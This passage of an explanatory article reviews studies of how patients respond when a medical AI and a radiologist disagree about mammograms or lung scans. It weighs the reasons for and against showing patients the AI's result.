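Madanay suggests two explanations for the minimizers' lukewarm response. They may have deferred to the AI, which would be automation bias in patients, or the AI's higher cancer risk may have frightened them. But the response may look lukewarm only because the sample was small. Only about 70 minimizers can have seen this version, and the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.19 to +0.47, which includes 0.43, the size of their reaction in the other direction. Participants also answered the questions about their preferences after reading the results, which could have influenced their answers.

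### Trust in the AI or caution?

Madanay concludes that patients may trust an AI over a clinician when the AI detects more and recommends more aggressive care. People's choices of test suggest a different reading, because more of them chose the immediate PET-CT when only the radiologist advised it (64%) than when only the AI did (52%). When both advised waiting, 37% still chose it.

The AI's warning therefore raised the share by about 15 percentage points and the radiologist's by about 28. People seem to have taken both warnings seriously but given the radiologist's more weight. If they had trusted the AI more, its warning should have had the larger effect, and if they had simply followed whoever was more worried, the two effects should have been equal.

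The experiment had no version in which both advised the PET-CT, so it can't show whether the AI's reassurance put anyone off. Detjen, Densky and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Trusted for a Second Opinion?*, tested all four combinations with 339 people, who imagined receiving advice about a biopsy after a mammogram. The table shows how many chose the biopsy. (The researchers report that 97% followed the physician when the advice conflicted. This must refer to cases where the physician recommended the biopsy, since most people went against the physician in the reverse case.)

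| | Physician advises a biopsy | Physician advises against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI advises a biopsy | 99% | 66% |
| AI advises against it | 97% | 25% |

When the physician advised against a biopsy, a warning from the AI raised the share of people who wanted one by 41 percentage points, but when the physician recommended a biopsy, reassurance from the AI lowered the share by only 2. If people trusted the AI's judgment in general, its reassurance would have swayed them too. Detjen and colleagues attribute the pattern to risk aversion, and found that people generally trusted physicians more than AI.

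In *Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms*, Ozcan, Dogan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 518 women who had come for a mammogram. Of these, 94.2% said they would have a follow-up examination if only the radiologist found something abnormal, and 92.6% said they would if only the AI did. But 88.9% wanted a radiologist to check an abnormal AI result first, while 51.3% wanted an AI to check a radiologist's. In *Patients' Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics*, Karger (2026) reports on German focus groups with 34 patients. Most would seek a third opinion if their physician doubted an AI's diagnosis, and only one would have trusted the AI and started treatment.

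Caution may also be the right response. In the lung experiment, someone who weighted both readings equally would put the chance of cancer at about 6%, the average of 1.5% and 10%. The advice shown to participants recommended a PET-CT for risks in that range. The researchers gave no accuracy figures and did not specify which reading was correct, so choosing the PET-CT against the radiologist's advice doesn't count as over-reliance on the AI.

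A version with a second radiologist in place of the AI would show how much the source of the warning matters. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) made a related comparison outside medicine by adding a second opinion, from either people or another AI, to an AI's recommendation. The effect depended on whether the second opinion agreed with the recommendation, but hardly on its source.

### A chatbot doctor asks for a second opinion

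*When AI Disagrees* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Penn State, examined disagreement about therapy rather than about whether to do more or less testing. According to Tutella's account for the university, *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (2026), 135 US adults had an online therapy session about everyday stress with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex concluded that cognitive behavioural therapy would suit them and offered to consult an AI assistant called CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed.

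People found the doctor's recommendation more credible when the AI agreed with it, but disagreement made medicine seem more uncertain to them, which reduced their trust in the doctor. The effect on uncertainty was especially strong among people who believed that machines are more accurate and objective than humans.

Chen and colleagues report in their abstract that people thought the doctor lazier when the AI agreed, perhaps because the consultation then seemed to add nothing. Tutella instead attributes the increase in perceived laziness to disagreement. The abstract is the better guide because the researchers wrote it, and it describes laziness as an effect of agreement both times it comes up.

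The experiment has limited relevance to screening. Whether a therapy suits someone is partly a matter of judgment, whereas a biopsy can settle whether a spot is cancer. Nobody risked missing a deadly disease by ignoring CareBot. The doctor was a chatbot, and the effects appeared only among people who found it fairly human-like. Still, neither answer was clearly more cautious, so the study suggests that disagreement can damage trust even without any fear of cancer. In the lung experiment, disagreement did not damage trust on average when the AI was the more reassuring of the two.

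### A normal mammogram with an AI warning

Irmici, Pesapane and colleagues in Milan randomly assigned 600 women who were having mammograms to imagine receiving one of four reports, according to their abstract in the European Society of Radiology's *Research Presentation Session*. In all four, the radiologist had found nothing abnormal. One report didn't mention AI, one added that the AI agreed, one added that the AI had flagged something, and one included the flag with a short note explaining false positives.

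| | Radiologist only | AI flag without a note |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the radiologist (0–100) | 90.1 | 73.0 |
| Worried | 16.0% | 58.0% |
| Would seek a second opinion | 8.7% | 50.0% |
| Would consider legal action | 38.7% | 60.7% |

With the note about how often the AI raises false alarms, only 25.3% were worried, and EMJ's *Patient Trust Drops with Discordant AI Mammography* reports that women's trust was largely preserved. But every AI flag in the study was a false alarm. The same note beside a correct flag could also calm a woman whose cancer the radiologist had missed. Researchers would have to test the note with correct flags too to find out whether it improves judgment or only reassures.

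These women imagined receiving the reports, as the participants in the biopsy experiment did. None of the studies here gave women both an AI's and a radiologist's reading of their own mammogram and then tracked what the women did next.

### Reasons to show patients the AI's result

Most patients say they want to see any disagreement between the AI and the radiologist. McGhee, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, surveyed 226 people who were about to have a CT or MRI scan in Alabama. If a doctor used AI, 86.1% wanted both the doctor's interpretation and the AI's result, whether or not the two agreed. If they disagreed, 90.5% wanted the report to explain why.

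Patients' answers were less clear on how a doctor who disagreed with the AI should proceed with their care. About half chose an option in which the doctor did not tell them the AI's result. The other half chose "other", but none of the listed options had the doctor tell them. Patients had also not yet experienced a disagreement, so they may have underestimated how much it would worry them.

A better reason is that the AI may be right. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives results from ScreenTrustCAD, a trial with 54,991 women in which radiologists discussed flagged mammograms before deciding whom to recall for more tests. They recalled 4.6% of the women flagged by the AI alone, compared with 14.2% of those flagged by a single radiologist. Among the women recalled, 22% of those flagged by the AI had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged by the radiologist.

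The 22% applies only to the AI flags that remained after the radiologists had dismissed most of them. Multiplying the two percentages shows that about 1 in 100 flags by the AI alone led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about 1 in 200 flags by a single radiologist. Any cancers in women the radiologists did not recall would raise these figures.

Manisha Bahl and colleagues looked back at 400 women whose cancer a radiologist had found at screening after their previous mammogram had been read as normal. In 158 of them (39.5%), an AI marked the cancer's location on the earlier mammogram. Hologic, which makes the software, funded the study. It included only women who turned out to have cancer, so it doesn't show how many healthy women the AI would have flagged.

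Both results are reasons for a radiologist to take an AI's flag seriously. They are a reason to show the flag to patients only because the radiologist might wrongly dismiss it, and a patient who knows about it could then ask for another opinion.

Hiding the result may not prevent disagreements either, because patients can consult a chatbot themselves. In interviews for *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, people said they trusted their physician more when a chatbot had reached the same conclusion. Patients who get a different answer from a chatbot might prefer to have heard about the disagreement from their doctor.

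### Reasons not to show it

Most AI flags are false alarms. In a study of nearly 3,000 women (Diagnostic Imaging, 2025), an AI and radiologists working without it each had a false positive rate of 10%. At that rate, the AI would wrongly flag 100 of every 1,000 healthy women. If radiologists rejected all of these flags and the women acted as those in Milan predicted they would, showing them the flags without a note would lead about 41 more of the 1,000 to seek a second opinion.

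Patients also have little basis for choosing between the two readings. Madanay points out that two recommendations can burden patients with deciding whose expertise to follow, but that giving only one may be too paternalistic if both are medically reasonable. The experiments suggest that many people would have the extra test, which protects them when the AI is right but exposes them to unnecessary procedures when it is wrong.

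Disclosure could also change what radiologists do. *Fault Lines* (Garris, 2025) describes Brown University-led research in which people blamed radiologists more for missing an abnormality if an AI had detected it. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, November 2026) reports a similar warning from researchers about malpractice suits. Radiologists who expect patients to see every flag might order tests they consider unnecessary. Telling people the AI's error rate may reduce this pressure. Michael Bernstein, who led the Brown research, told AJMC (*AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability*, 2026) that people who knew the error rate were more sympathetic to a radiologist who had wrongly disagreed with the AI.

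Agreement between the AI and the radiologist can also mislead patients, because it looks like two independent opinions. In an experiment described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, researchers altered some of an AI's results to make them wrong. Radiologists who saw the AI's answer before deciding showed automation bias in 36.1% of these cases. A patient who read that the two agreed would not know that the radiologist had followed the AI's mistake.

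### Settling the disagreement first

Hospitals can avoid some of these problems by resolving disagreements before the patient sees the report. At Johns Hopkins Medicine, a radiologist and an AI read each mammogram separately. The radiologist then rechecks anything the AI flags, and a second radiologist reviews the mammogram if a question remains. The patient's report could then give one recommendation and explain any flag that the radiologists rejected.

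Cheng Chen suggests that doctors could mention a disagreement indirectly, by saying that one of their tools has highlighted a few points worth exploring. This may cause less alarm, but it explains less than most patients in McGhee and colleagues' study wanted. S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State, who worked with Chen on the chatbot-doctor experiment, recommends giving a possible reason for the disagreement, such as that the AI was trained mostly on patients unlike this one.

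A reason based on the patient's own scan would be even more useful. For example, a radiologist might write that the AI marked a spot that has not changed in five years. Unlike a general note about false alarms, this reason would not apply to every flag, and another doctor could check it against the earlier scans.
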